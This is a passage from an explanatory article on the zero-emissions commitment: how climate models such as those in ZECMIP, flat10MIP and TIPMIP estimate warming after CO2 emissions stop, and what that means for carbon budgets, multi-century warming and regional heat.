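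| Period and method | Emissions that would have held CO2 level (PgC a year) | Same, in billion tonnes of CO2 | Share of actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2025, average share absorbed | 5.5 | 20 | 49% |
| 2025, estimated land and ocean uptake | 6.8 | 25 | 58% |
| 2025, emissions minus growth in the air | 7.3 | 27 | 62% |
| 2024, emissions minus growth in the air (assuming 2025's emissions) | 3.7 | 14 | 32% |

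The ten-year average of 49% is the best basis for a general figure, and the last two rows of the table average out to almost the same amount. Applying 49% to the emissions projected for 2026 gives the 21 billion tonnes mentioned earlier. Holding the concentration fixed would therefore mean halving emissions immediately, while still emitting more CO2 each year than China, the United States and the European Union now emit together from fossil fuels.

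The required emissions would then decline. At a fixed concentration, the surface ocean and the faster-growing plants and soils gradually come into balance with the air and absorb less. Eventually only slow processes are left, chiefly the mixing of carbon into the deep ocean. The decline would be uneven. Carbon Brief expects the current El Niño to weaken the land sink in 2027, so the emissions that would hold CO2 constant would fall that year and then recover.

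The preprint by Sanderson and colleagues puts the timescale of carbon uptake after emissions stop at about 30 to 80 years. If uptake at a fixed concentration faded exponentially with a timescale of 60 years, the emissions needed to hold that concentration would fall from 21 billion tonnes a year to about 18 billion after ten years, 9 billion after fifty and 4 billion after a hundred. The real decline would probably be slower, because the air would keep all its excess CO2.

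Over the century these emissions would total about 1,000 billion tonnes. At a transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, they would cause almost 0.5 °C of warming. A timescale of 30 years would give about 0.3 °C, and one of 80 years slightly more than 0.5 °C. These amounts are close to the warming of about half a degree in the 2005 models. The match is partly coincidental, because those models started from 2000 and also held other gases and aerosols fixed.

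The calculation also shows why the older figure is compatible with a zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) near zero. If warming follows total emissions, the further warming at a fixed concentration roughly equals the warming from the CO2 that people must emit to keep it fixed. Anyone who attributes that half degree to past emissions and then adds the warming expected from future emissions therefore counts some of the same warming twice.

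### The correction and why the older message lasted

In a 2010 letter to *Nature Geoscience*, Damon Matthews and Andrew Weaver drew on simulations in which emissions stopped to compare fixed atmospheric concentrations, under which the temperature keeps climbing, with zero emissions, under which it stays roughly level. Gavin Schmidt (2010), in *Climate change commitments*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, explained that people often called the warming under fixed concentrations the climate change commitment. He agreed with Matthews and Weaver that society has inertia as well as the climate.

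In *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, published in *Science* in 2013, Matthews and Susan Solomon argued that people had misread the fixed-concentration result as evidence that more warming was inevitable however fast emissions fell. The warming that CO2 has already caused is irreversible in practice, because it will persist for many centuries unless people remove the gas, but further warming depends mainly on further emissions.

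In interviews from 2020 onwards, the climate scientist Michael Mann said that temperatures would stop rising within three to five years of emissions ending, rather than after the 25 to 30 years people had often assumed. He has traced the older assumption to earlier models that took the CO2 concentration as an input, in which stopping the rise in CO2 meant holding the concentration at its last value.

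This doesn't explain as well why the message persisted after the IPCC defined a zero-emission commitment in 2007 as it explains where the message came from. The wording was probably a bigger reason. "Committed" and "in the pipeline" describe the fixed-concentration case but leave out the condition that concentrations stay fixed. The half-degree figure was also useful to anyone arguing against delay, as the ocean's slowness to warm had been in 1979.

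### What the experiment still measures

Holding the concentration fixed remains the standard way to study how the ocean delays warming, because it keeps changes in the carbon cycle out of the result. An early example is *Transient Climate Response to Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (1982), in which Bryan, Komro and colleagues quadrupled CO2 in a single step in a three-dimensional model. At first, the sea surface warmed much faster in the tropics than at high latitudes.

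The same kind of experiment gives a model's ECS. The realised warming fraction is the warming when CO2 doubles, in a run where CO2 rises by 1% a year, divided by the ECS. Of Meehl's two models, PCM had warmed by 1.3 °C at doubling, about 62% of its ECS of 2.1 °C, and CCSM3 by 1.5 °C, about 56% of its ECS of 2.7 °C. How quickly the remaining warming occurs depends largely on how the ocean mixes heat downwards. Modellers can check that mixing against the observed spread of radiocarbon and industrial chlorofluorocarbons through the sea.

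Fixed-forcing calculations are also still central to the argument over how high the ECS is, including Hansen's 2023 paper on warming in the pipeline.

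## Model experiments that stop CO2 emissions

Soon after the two 2005 papers on fixed concentrations, other researchers began to run models with no emissions. In 2006, Bill Hare and Malte Meinshausen used MAGICC, the simple model behind Wigley's estimates, to simulate the temperature after all human emissions stopped, including aerosols. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira introduced the CO2-only version of the zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) in 2008. They used the University of Victoria model (UVic), an intermediate-complexity model that simplifies parts of the climate so that it can simulate thousands of years without much computing time. Matthews and Caldeira found that a steady global temperature requires CO2 emissions close to zero.

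In the same year, Gian-Kasper Plattner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in several intermediate-complexity models and found a ZEC near zero or negative. Susan Solomon and colleagues concluded in 2009 that the warming would be largely irreversible for a thousand years after emissions stopped. Full Earth system models soon gave similar results.

Only a few models had run the experiment, and the experimental designs differed. MacDougall and colleagues point out that a 2013 comparison's results were skewed towards cooling because some of its models ran with slightly negative emissions instead of zero. The IPCC set ZEC to zero when it calculated carbon budgets for its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C. ZEC was the only one of the five quantities in that calculation whose uncertainty the IPCC did not formally assess.

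### How ZECMIP worked

Researchers set up ZECMIP to fill this gap before the IPCC's next assessment. CDRMIP, a group that compares models of carbon dioxide removal, issued the call for participants, *Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project (ZECMIP)* (2019). The group required only one simulation from each modelling centre because the centres already had a full programme of runs for the IPCC. Nine full Earth system models and nine intermediate-complexity models took part.

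The essential simulation starts from a standard test in which CO2 rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level. Because modellers specify the concentration in this test, they calculate the matching emissions afterwards by adding the carbon that the land and ocean absorbed to the carbon that built up in the air. Once cumulative emissions reach 1,000 PgC, they set emissions to zero and let the model's carbon cycle determine the CO2 concentration. The full models reached that total after 61 to 71 years. The project asked modellers to continue the full-model runs for at least another century, and the intermediate-complexity runs for at least a thousand years.

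ZEC50 is the average temperature from 40 to 59 years after emissions stop, minus the temperature at the stop. Temperature varies naturally from year to year, so modellers normally average it over 20 years. Around the stop, however, that average would combine ten years of steep warming with ten nearly flat years. It would be too low, which would make ZEC look too high. The starting temperature therefore comes from the parallel run in which CO2 kept rising.

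### What the 18 models found

CO2 fell in every model, by 52 to 91 ppm in the first 50 years. The temperature response varied much more, with ZEC50 ranging from −0.36 to +0.29 °C (median −0.05 °C, standard deviation 0.19 °C). Ten models ended within 0.1 °C of their starting temperature, six cooled by more than that, and two warmed by more.

The average is given as −0.07 °C in the paper's abstract and −0.06 °C in its main text. The 18 values average −0.065 °C, so the difference is probably due to rounding. *Corrigendum to "Is there warming in the pipeline?"* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) deals only with funding details.

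The table gives the results that MacDougall and colleagues list for the nine full Earth system models, along with each model's equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).

| Model | ECS (°C) | ZEC after 50 years (°C) | ZEC after 90 years (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorESM2 (Norway) | 2.6 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| CESM2 (United States) | 5.1 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| GFDL-ESM2M (United States) | 2.4 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
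| MPI-ESM (Germany) | 2.8 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| CanESM5 (Canada) | 5.7 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| MIROC-ES2L (Japan) | 2.7 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| ACCESS (Australia) | 3.9 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| CNRM-ESM2-1 (France) | 4.8 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| UKESM1 (United Kingdom) | 5.4 | +0.28 | +0.33 |

The nine more detailed models cool by an average of about 0.12 °C in the 50 years after emissions stop, while the nine intermediate-complexity models show almost no change on average. A later paper, *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, reports a multi-model median cooling of 0.19 °C at 50 years after an abrupt stop.

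A model's ECS barely predicts its ZEC. CESM2 and UKESM1 both have an ECS above 5 °C, but CESM2 cools by 0.31 °C after emissions stop, while UKESM1 warms by 0.28 °C. Across all 18 models, the correlation between ECS and ZEC is 0.04. MacDougall and colleagues did not find this surprising, because ZEC is a small difference between two large effects, and such differences rarely correlate with the quantities that produce them.

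Within a single model, however, a higher ECS raises ZEC. Between versions with an ECS of 2 °C and 5 °C, ZEC50 rose from 0.01 to 0.18 °C in the Swiss Bern model and from −0.15 to 0.22 °C in UVic. A high real-world ECS would therefore be some reason to expect a higher ZEC, though other differences between models can easily outweigh this effect.

A model's behaviour before emissions stop is more informative. Ocean heat uptake fell most in models where it had been high before the stop, and strong carbon sinks mostly stayed strong. The link between behaviour before and after the stop was weakest for the land sink, which matters because the land largely determines whether the surface warms or cools over the first 50 years. The Russian model IAPRAS had the weakest land sink and the highest ZEC50.

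### Larger totals and slower endings

Some of the models repeated the experiment with totals of 750 and 2,000 PgC. Average ZEC50 was −0.03 °C after 750 PgC and +0.10 °C after 2,000 PgC, with a wider range of −0.40 to +0.52 °C after the larger total. A different set of models ran each version, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. But all five full Earth system models run with more than one total had a higher ZEC after the larger one. The intermediate-complexity models gave mixed results, and one of them, PLASIM-GENIE, cooled much more after larger emissions. In most models the land took up less carbon after 2,000 PgC than after the smaller totals.

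ZECMIP's gradual runs, in which emissions followed a bell-shaped curve, ended up at nearly the same temperature as the sudden-stop runs. But the temperature change after emissions reached zero was generally much smaller in the gradual runs, because some of the change had already happened while emissions were falling.

With a total of 750 PgC, emissions ended between years 51 and 60 in the sudden-stop runs and in year 100 in the gradual runs. The sudden-stop runs had therefore been adjusting for 40 to 50 years when the gradual runs reached zero emissions. Since both reached about the same temperature, most of that adjustment must also have happened in the gradual runs before their emissions ended.

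This is closer to what would happen in practice. In the second half of the 750 PgC curve, annual emissions fell by an average of 0.39 PgC each year, compared with 0.29 PgC in the strictest scenarios of the IPCC's 1.5 °C report. If the world cut emissions at such a rate, any further warming or cooling after net zero CO2 would be small for several decades.

### flat10MIP: the same emissions for every model

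The 1% test was designed for other purposes and is not well suited to measuring ZEC. Models have different carbon sinks, so they need different emissions to produce the same concentrations. Their ZEC estimates may therefore differ partly because they followed different emissions pathways.

The test also concentrates emissions at the end. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *flat10MIP* that matching the 1% rise takes about 10 PgC a year at first but 16 to 22 PgC a year by the time the total reaches 1,000 PgC. On average, the second half of that total is emitted in about 26 years. ZECMIP's main runs therefore cut emissions to zero instantly from well above today's rate of nearly 12 PgC a year, when much of the CO2 is recent and the ocean and land have had little time to respond to it.

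In flat10MIP, modellers directly specify emissions of 10 PgC a year for 100 years and zero after that. Total emissions reach exactly 1,000 PgC in year 100 in every model, so the warming at that point gives the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) without further calculation, and any later differences come from the models rather than the emissions. Nine Earth system models, one of them from an older generation, took part, along with UVic and three simple climate models.

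Temperatures again stayed roughly level after CO2 emissions stopped. ZEC, whether positive or negative, was closer to zero than in the 1% runs. The average reduction in the size of ZEC50 for Earth system models is 30% according to the abstract, but about 25% according to the main text.

The TCRE was also lower, by 0.12 °C per 1,000 PgC on average. Both differences arise because the climate is closer to balance when steadier emissions stop, so the models have warmed slightly less by then and have less adjustment left. Ninety years after emissions stopped, average temperatures in the two designs differed by only 0.05 °C. The choice of experiment therefore affects how the warming is divided between TCRE and ZEC more than it affects the total.

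flat10MIP has a weakness of its own, which is that each Earth system model ran each experiment only once. Natural variation can shift even a 20-year average, and ZEC is small enough for that to matter. Sanderson and colleagues recommend at least three runs per model in the next round of international model comparisons, CMIP7, which has adopted the flat10 experiments for its first batch.

### How much of ZEC comes before net zero

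Another flat10MIP experiment lowers emissions from 10 PgC a year to zero over 50 years, then keeps lowering them at the same rate into net removal. Jenkins and colleagues worked out in 2022 that on a symmetrical path like this, half of the ZEC should have appeared by the time emissions reach net zero. In similar experiments published in 2023, Koven and colleagues also found that about half of it had appeared by then.

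Most of the CO2 on such a path is decades old by the time emissions reach zero, so the climate's adjustment to it is well under way. Emissions in the last few years of the decline add little warming, and if the adjustment to earlier emissions is causing cooling, this can outweigh that warming and make the temperature peak before net zero. As a rough example, a ZEC50 of −0.1 °C amounts to cooling of 0.002 °C a year. At a TCRE of 1.65 °C per 1,000 PgC, that would cancel the warming from about 1.2 PgC of emissions a year, so the temperature would peak once emissions fell to around a tenth of today's level. With a positive ZEC, the peak would come after net zero.

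Both happened in flat10MIP, though temperature peaked early in most of the Earth system models. Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the temperature during the removal phase by adding each model's ZEC to the warming expected from its total emissions. This explained some, but not all, of the departures from proportionality, and it missed changes late in the removal phase in several models.

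### Why the models disagree

Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, set out to measure how much of the disagreement comes from heat and how much from carbon. They used the nine full Earth system models from ZECMIP and divided the temperature after the stop by the temperature at the stop. A result above 1 means further warming, and one below 1 means cooling. They then wrote this ratio as a product:

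temperature ratio = thermal factor × radiative factor × carbon factor

Each factor is measured relative to its value when emissions stopped. The thermal factor is the warming per unit of forcing, which increases as the ocean takes up less heat. The carbon factor is the extra CO2 still in the air, which decreases as the sinks absorb it. The radiative factor is the forcing per unit of extra CO2, which increases slightly as the CO2 concentration falls.

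After 50 years the three factors averaged 1.22, 1.09 and 0.69. Their product is about 0.92, close to the average temperature ratio of 0.93, which means the planet had lost about 7% of its warming. The individual changes are larger than the net change, so a modest error in either the thermal or the carbon factor can change the sign of ZEC.

Williams and colleagues varied one factor at a time and attributed 58% of the variance in ZEC across models to the thermal factor, 40% to the carbon factor and 2% to the radiative factor. Within the carbon factor, the land sink accounted for 78% of the variance and the ocean sink for 22%. The land sink therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the total variance, less than the thermal factor but much more than the ocean sink. These percentages are approximate because they come from only nine models.

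This is compatible with ZECMIP's finding that the land sink determines the sign, because the two analyses address different questions. The land sink brings the average across models close to zero, while the differences around that average are due more to heat. For example, UKESM1 warms because its thermal factor is high and its carbon sinks are only moderate, while the French model has an equally strong thermal effect but sinks that nearly cancel it.

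The team also tested whether past observations could narrow the range. They ran a fast model called WASP 10 million times with different settings and kept the 1,138 versions that matched the historical record. In the 1% experiment, these versions gave a median ZEC50 of −0.10 °C, with 90% of results between −0.47 and +0.43 °C. With flat10 emissions, the median was −0.06 °C and the range was −0.25 to +0.41 °C. A model can therefore match the historical record and still warm by another 0.4 °C after emissions stop, although few versions did.

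### What the runs leave out

ZECMIP kept every influence except CO2 at its pre-industrial level. The simulations included no sulphur pollution, no extra methane and no expansion of farmland, so the results do not show what would happen if all emissions stopped together. MacDougall and colleagues planned to add these influences in a second round.

Most of the ZECMIP models also leave out processes that affect land carbon. Only eight of the 18 included nitrogen, only ACCESS also included phosphorus, and many left out permafrost. These omissions could make the land sink look too strong and ZEC too low. Williams and colleagues suspect this happens in the Canadian, French and GFDL models, which have no nitrogen limit and the largest land sinks of the nine models they studied. Across ZECMIP, though, including nitrogen made little difference to the typical land uptake after emissions stopped.

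The models are also not all independent. NorESM2 and CESM2, the two full models that cool most after 50 years, use the same land model and share parts of their atmosphere. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for cooling than agreement between independent models would be, and with so few models it noticeably affects the average. The results suggest that a ZEC of more than a few tenths of a degree over 50 years is unlikely, but they don't settle whether it is positive or negative. MacDougall and colleagues likewise judged a value near zero most likely, and cautioned that models alone could not rule out substantial further warming.

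The IPCC's 2021 assessment similarly kept zero as its central estimate of the zero-emissions commitment, with an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3°C either way.

### What this means for the carbon budget

That uncertainty has a large effect on how much CO2 people can still emit. The five quantities used to calculate the remaining carbon budget fit together as follows:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases and aerosols − ZEC) / TCRE − correction for missing feedbacks

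The part in brackets is the warming left for CO2 to cause. Dividing it by the TCRE converts it into tonnes, and the last term allows for processes such as permafrost thaw that the models omit.

Forster and colleagues give a remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes of CO2 for a limit of 1.5 °C, which corresponds to only about 0.06 °C of warming. Each 0.1 °C of ZEC changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, so ZECMIP's standard deviation of 0.19 °C is equivalent to about 420 billion tonnes, more than three times the budget. The 2026 preprint on the decomposition of ZEC, whose ten models used flat10 emissions, reports a smaller spread of 0.12 °C, but even that is equivalent to about 270 billion tonnes.

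The uncertainty is a smaller share of the carbon budget for 2 °C. The extra half degree adds about 1,100 billion tonnes to the budget at the same TCRE, before allowing for any further warming from other gases. One standard deviation in ZECMIP is then about a third of the total budget.

The TCRE and ZEC used in this calculation need to come from the same kind of experiment. Combining the lower TCRE from flat10MIP with the more negative ZEC from the 1% runs would count some of the same cooling twice and make the budget too large.

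If ZEC were +0.29 °C, the top of ZECMIP's range, cancelling the extra warming would require removing about 640 billion tonnes of CO2, nearly 15 years of emissions at the current rate. Some of that warming would appear before net zero, when governments could still respond by cutting emissions faster. If warming continued over later centuries, the removal needed to offset it could be spread over a similar period. MacDougall and colleagues consider this a much smaller challenge than the cuts needed in the next few decades.

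## What the models show over centuries and at higher warming

Most of the evidence for a zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) near zero covers the first 50 to 100 years after about 1,000 PgC of emissions. Over that period the balance depends partly on the land sink. In ZECMIP, this sink shrinks by about half within 20 years after emissions stop and by nearly 90% within 50, and is close to zero after a century, according to *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization*. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2 for much longer. Joos and colleagues followed 100 PgC of CO2 released under present-day conditions and found that after 1,000 years, on average, 59% was in the ocean, 16% was on land and 25% was still in the air.

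After the first century, the ocean's carbon uptake has to offset the ocean's delayed warming with almost no contribution from other processes. Only a few modelling groups have run full Earth system models long enough to see whether it does.

### Runs that last for centuries

In one of the first such runs, published in 2015, Thomas Frölicher and David Paynter used the American model GFDL-ESM2M and stopped emissions once the surface had warmed by 2 °C. The surface cooled for some decades and then warmed for several centuries, with an additional 0.5 °C of warming 1,000 years after emissions stopped. In ZECMIP, the same model simulated 0.27 °C of cooling over 50 years, so its short-term result did not indicate the later warming.

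An earlier simulation by Frölicher followed a similar course. Eco-Business' *Warming ‘will be hard to reverse’* reported that the simulated planet cooled for a century, then warmed by 0.37 °C over the next 400 years. Frölicher told the outlet that, if this was correct, total emissions would have to stay below 750 PgC, instead of the usual 1,000 PgC, to keep warming under 2 °C. The lower budget matters only if the 2 °C limit has to hold for centuries, because the simulated planet cooled for the first hundred years.

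The finding also challenged the idea that warming stays proportional to total emissions. Winton, Stouffer and colleagues explained in *Multi-century warming could exceed expectations from past carbon emissions* that governments can use this proportionality to derive an emissions cap from the warming observed so far. Renewed warming centuries later would make such a cap too high.

Earlier intermediate-complexity models did not show cooling followed by renewed warming. In ZECMIP's long runs, some models of this type simulated continued warming for centuries or longer, while others simulated substantial cooling. In PLASIM-GENIE, CO2 began to rise again about 600 years after emissions stopped because soils released more carbon than the ocean was still absorbing.

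The most extensive set of long runs comes from the Australian model ACCESS-ESM-1.5. In *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay*, King, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues analysed seven 1,000-year simulations. Each simulation follows a very high emissions scenario until CO2 emissions stop abruptly, the first in 2030 and the others at five-year intervals to 2060. Total emissions by the stopping date range from 591 PgC in the earliest case to 1,199 PgC in the latest. The modellers also returned methane, other greenhouse gases and aerosols to their 1850 levels and held vegetation cover fixed.

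Removing the other gases causes some cooling at first, but the planet then warms slowly for the rest of the 1,000 years, slightly faster in the runs where emissions stopped later. King and colleagues still detect the warming when they measure from the second century onwards, so it is not just a rebound from the initial cooling. In ZECMIP, the ACCESS model's ZEC was within 0.03 °C of zero at both 50 and 90 years, so a ZEC near zero over a century does not guarantee a stable temperature over a millennium.

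Too few long runs exist to say how typical this is. In *Extended net zero simulations are critical for informed decision making*, King, Abram and colleagues note that most net-zero experiments end after about 300 years, and they propose that each modelling centre extend two runs to 1,000 years. They would include only models that conserve mass and energy well, because otherwise a small numerical error could accumulate over centuries and look like a response to past emissions.

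If the long-term warming is real, an additional 0.5 °C over 1,000 years would be about one-fiftieth as fast as present human-induced warming. At the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) used earlier, people could offset it by removing roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, less than 3% of what they now emit, but they would have to continue for all 1,000 years.

### Stopping at higher temperatures

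ZECMIP results had already suggested that ZEC increases with total emissions, but a different set of models had run each version of the experiment. The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) offers a cleaner test. Each model receives constant CO2 emissions, chosen to warm the surface by 2 °C per century. Emissions stop at a set level of warming (2 and 4 °C are standard), so models with different sensitivities stop at the same temperature instead of the same total emissions.

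Gibbs, Jones and colleagues presented a first comparison, *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, at a conference in May 2026. When emissions stop at up to 2 °C of warming, the models behave fairly similarly and ZEC stays close to zero. At higher levels of warming, the models differ more and most continue to warm. These results are preliminary, and the abstract gives neither the number of models nor their individual temperatures, so for now it supports a direction of change but not a specific size.

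The preprint *Zero Emissions Commitment depends on warming level* gives figures for one model, the British UKESM1.2, in runs where emissions stop at 1.5 to 6 °C of warming. ZEC was near zero up to 2 °C, but at higher levels it reached 0.2 to 0.6 °C after about 150 years. Offsetting 0.6 °C would require removing about 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2, or 9 billion tonnes a year over 150 years. That is about a fifth of current emissions and far more than would be needed to offset the slow warming in GFDL-ESM2M.

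An earlier version of the model, UKESM1, warmed by 0.28 °C in the 50 years after emissions stopped in ZECMIP, which seems at odds with a ZEC near zero at 2 °C of warming. The flat10MIP results suggest that steadier emissions before the stop may explain part of the difference.

The preprint attributes the increase in ZEC to a larger energy imbalance when emissions stop and to weaker carbon sinks, particularly the land sink, which becomes saturated. Forcing also depends on the logarithm of the CO2 concentration, so the same fall in concentration removes less forcing when it starts from a higher level. A fall of 76 ppm from 550 ppm removes 0.8 watts per square metre, but the same fall from 900 ppm removes only about 0.47. To remove 0.8 from that higher level, the sinks would have to take up 124 ppm.

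Researchers still disagree about which of these causes matters most. In a 2025 abstract on the British model, *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) at Different Warming Levels*, Gibbs, Wiltshire and colleagues found that the zero-emissions commitment varies with temperature mainly because of changes in physical feedbacks, which determine how much heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. They also suggested that both the duration and the size of the warming matter, because they affect how far the climate is from equilibrium when emissions stop.

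Watanabe and Watanabe (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of the Zero Emission Commitment using MIROC-ES2L*, ran their model with emissions of 10 PgC a year for 1,000 years and started separate zero-emission runs when warming reached various levels between 2 and 8 °C. The surface tended to cool in the runs that started at lower warming levels and to warm in those that started at higher ones. They attribute this difference to how much the ocean's heat uptake weakens after emissions stop and how much forcing the carbon sinks remove, both of which vary with temperature. They also used the model's energy budget to estimate the ZEC once the climate has fully adjusted, and found it similar to the ZEC of the first 200 years. If that held in other models, runs of a few centuries might be enough to estimate the long-term temperature, though the renewed warming in GFDL-ESM2M is a reason for caution.

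ZEC rises with warming in both MIROC-ES2L and the British model, which is somewhat more convincing because their ZEC values differed widely in ZECMIP. The evidence for a threshold at 2 °C is weaker, since TIPMIP has no standard level between 2 and 4 °C and none of the proposed mechanisms would make ZEC change suddenly at 2 °C. The threshold is still relevant to policy, because human-induced warming would reach 2 °C around 2050 if it continued at 0.27 °C per decade. The near-zero result is therefore best supported for a world that reaches net zero CO2 before then.

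### Slow processes missing from the models

Full Earth system models leave out or simplify several processes that could change the temperature after emissions stop. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* collects its co-authors' judgements of how much each process could alter ZEC over decades, centuries and millennia, in broad classes of about 1%, 10% or more than 10%. Because ZEC may be zero, these percentages are hard to convert into degrees, so they are more useful for ranking the processes than for adding up their effects.

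| Process | Possible effect on ZEC | When it matters most | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low clouds responding to the pattern of ocean warming | Warming, about 10% | Decades | Unknown for falling emissions |
| Plant growth responding to CO2 | Either direction, more than 10% | Decades | Medium confidence |
| Tropical forests responding to heat and drought | Either direction, about 10% | Decades | Low confidence |
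| Fire | Either direction, about 1% | Decades | Low confidence |
| Atlantic and Southern Ocean overturning | Warming, about 10% each | Centuries | Poorly understood |
| Permafrost carbon | Warming, about 1% at first and later more than 10% | Centuries to millennia | Low confidence |
| Spread of northern forests | Cooling, about 1% at first and later 10% | Centuries to millennia | Speculative |
| Ice sheets | Either direction, more than 10% | Millennia | No confidence in direction or size |

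Changes in low clouds over the ocean could affect warming within decades. These clouds reflect sunlight, and more of them form when the temperature difference between the hottest tropical waters and the rest of the ocean is larger. When CO2 stays high, this difference usually shrinks in the models, so fewer low clouds form and the surface warms further. But researchers have mostly studied rising or constant forcing, and nobody yet knows how the pattern of ocean temperatures would change as emissions fell to zero.

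On land, the largest source of uncertainty is how plants respond to CO2 in the air, and the review found no evidence that models are biased in one direction. Tropical forests may lose carbon as heat and drought reduce growth and kill trees, and the review considers a tipping point in the Amazon a credible risk if warming reaches 2 °C. However, measurements of how the tropics as a whole respond to warm years suggest a smaller loss. Fire may change little if the temperature stays level, but no one had tested this for a world with zero emissions.

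Ocean circulation affects warming over a longer period because it carries heat and carbon into the deep sea. The Atlantic overturning circulation is likely to keep weakening after emissions stop, stabilize within decades and recover over centuries. It began to recover in runs of 500 to 600 years with the Canadian model CanESM2. In ACCESS-ESM-1.5, a slight recovery becomes detectable within two or three centuries, but the circulation also weakens less in that model than in most others under high emissions. Changes in the Southern Ocean are harder to predict, partly because models poorly represent how its densest water forms.

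Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds plant remains that decay once it thaws and release CO2 and methane. The release will probably be small this century, but it will continue for as long as the warmth does, and the lost carbon will not return on human timescales. Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries*, expect thaw to intensify for centuries even if warming stabilises at 1.5 to 2 °C. Large-scale models omit abrupt thaw, in which ice-rich ground collapses quickly and can release more methane.

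Plant growth may offset some of this loss, because thawed soil releases nutrients and forests can spread north into land that used to be too cold. In one estimate from the review, expanding vegetation gains about as much carbon as permafrost loses, but both figures are very uncertain. Few models simulate permafrost loss or vegetation expansion, and because the two may cancel out, omitting both does not clearly make ZEC too low.

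Methane frozen into the seabed is very unlikely to be released in substantial amounts this century. The review cites calculations in which ocean warming of more than 3 °C eventually releases enough methane to add 0.4 to 0.5 °C of warming, but published estimates of the carbon involved range from 35 to 940 PgC.

Melting ice sheets affect temperature as well as sea level. They expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight, while their meltwater spreads over the sea surface and can slow the overturning circulation. This slowdown changes clouds and the pattern of ocean warming. In the Earth system models used so far, ice sheets do not respond to the climate, so the models omit these effects.

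The review concludes that more of the uncertainties point towards additional warming than towards cooling, especially over centuries and millennia. This is a reason to treat zero further warming as an optimistic estimate for the distant future. This conclusion is weaker evidence than a model result because it rests on the review team's judgement, and the team had only low or speculative confidence in many of the individual effects.

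### Regional changes behind a steady average

Regional climates could keep changing even if the global average temperature were stable. In the ACCESS runs, the Southern Ocean and nearby land keep warming for centuries, while many inland areas of the Northern Hemisphere cool and the tropics change little. Melbourne warms and New York cools, though natural variation hides the trend in some runs.

The two hemispheres differ mainly because of the ocean. Around Antarctica, old water rises from the deep ocean and carries heat northwards, so the surface there has warmed slowly and much of its warming is still to come. Continental interiors have no such delay and begin to cool as the CO2 concentration falls.

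King and colleagues compared the first 30 years after each stop with every later 30-year period to separate these changes from natural variation. Over time, detectable warming spreads across more of the planet and detectable cooling covers less. But since most of the warming is over the sea, more people live in places that cool than in places that warm. Similarly, rainfall increases over a larger area than it decreases, but the decreases affect more people.

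Antarctic sea ice keeps shrinking after emissions stop, and it shrinks more when they stop later. Arctic summer sea ice recovers slightly in some runs, but when emissions stop in 2050 or later, the Arctic Ocean stays almost free of ice in September.

Results at this scale are less reliable than the global average because they come from one model and an artificial stop to emissions. Other gases return suddenly to 1850 levels, which cools most regions at first and affects the comparison with later periods. When the team used years 101 to 130 as the baseline instead, fewer people lived in areas with significant cooling.

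### What a five-year delay does

In the seven ACCESS runs, delaying the end of emissions from 2030 to 2035 makes 51% of the Earth's surface detectably warmer on average over the following 1,000 years. A ten-year delay raises this to 84%, and a 30-year delay to almost the entire surface. For the hottest day of the year, which varies more, the figures are 41%, 69% and 96%.

These delays add more CO2 than real delays of the same length probably would, because the underlying scenario has high emissions. A five-year delay adds 74 PgC, slightly more than six years of emissions at the 2026 rate, and a 30-year delay adds 608 PgC, more than 50 years' worth. At the current TCRE, 74 PgC causes about 0.12 °C of warming.

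The effect of a delay is therefore mostly ordinary warming from additional emissions, which would occur even if ZEC were exactly zero. More than 900 years after emissions stop, global temperatures in the long 2030 and 2060 runs are still as far apart as they were at the beginning, and the temperatures of individual years in the two runs do not overlap.

Extreme heat also persists after emissions stop. *Deadly, record-breaking heatwaves locked in for 1,000 years*, a press release from the ARC Centre of Excellence for 21st Century Weather about research led by Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick, reports that heatwaves become hotter, longer and more frequent with each five-year delay in reaching net zero between 2030 and 2060. Most measures show no decline over the next 1,000 years. In some regions, heatwaves keep getting worse if net zero comes in 2050 or later. Countries near the equator would then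 have at least one heatwave a year that breaks today's records.

"Locked in" in the headline mostly means that heatwaves fail to ease after net zero, not that they increase further everywhere. Continued warming of the Southern Ocean may make some heatwaves worse. Andrew King, a co-author, expects adapting housing, health services and public infrastructure to take centuries, at a cost that depends heavily on when emissions stop.

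## Estimates from the measured energy budget when all emissions stop

Experiments that stop only CO2 emissions leave out the loss of aerosol cooling that would follow any end to fossil-fuel burning. If all human emissions stopped at once, the surface would probably warm by a few tenths of a degree within about a decade and then slowly cool. Researchers have estimated these changes mostly with simple models, using a climate sensitivity calculated from the warming and heat uptake measured so far.

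### The order of events after a full stop

The aerosols would disappear first, within days to weeks. Their loss would add 0.96 watts per square metre to the forcing, based on Forster and colleagues' central estimate for 2025, bringing the total to about 4.06. Much of the resulting warming would come in the first decade, because the upper ocean responds within a few years.

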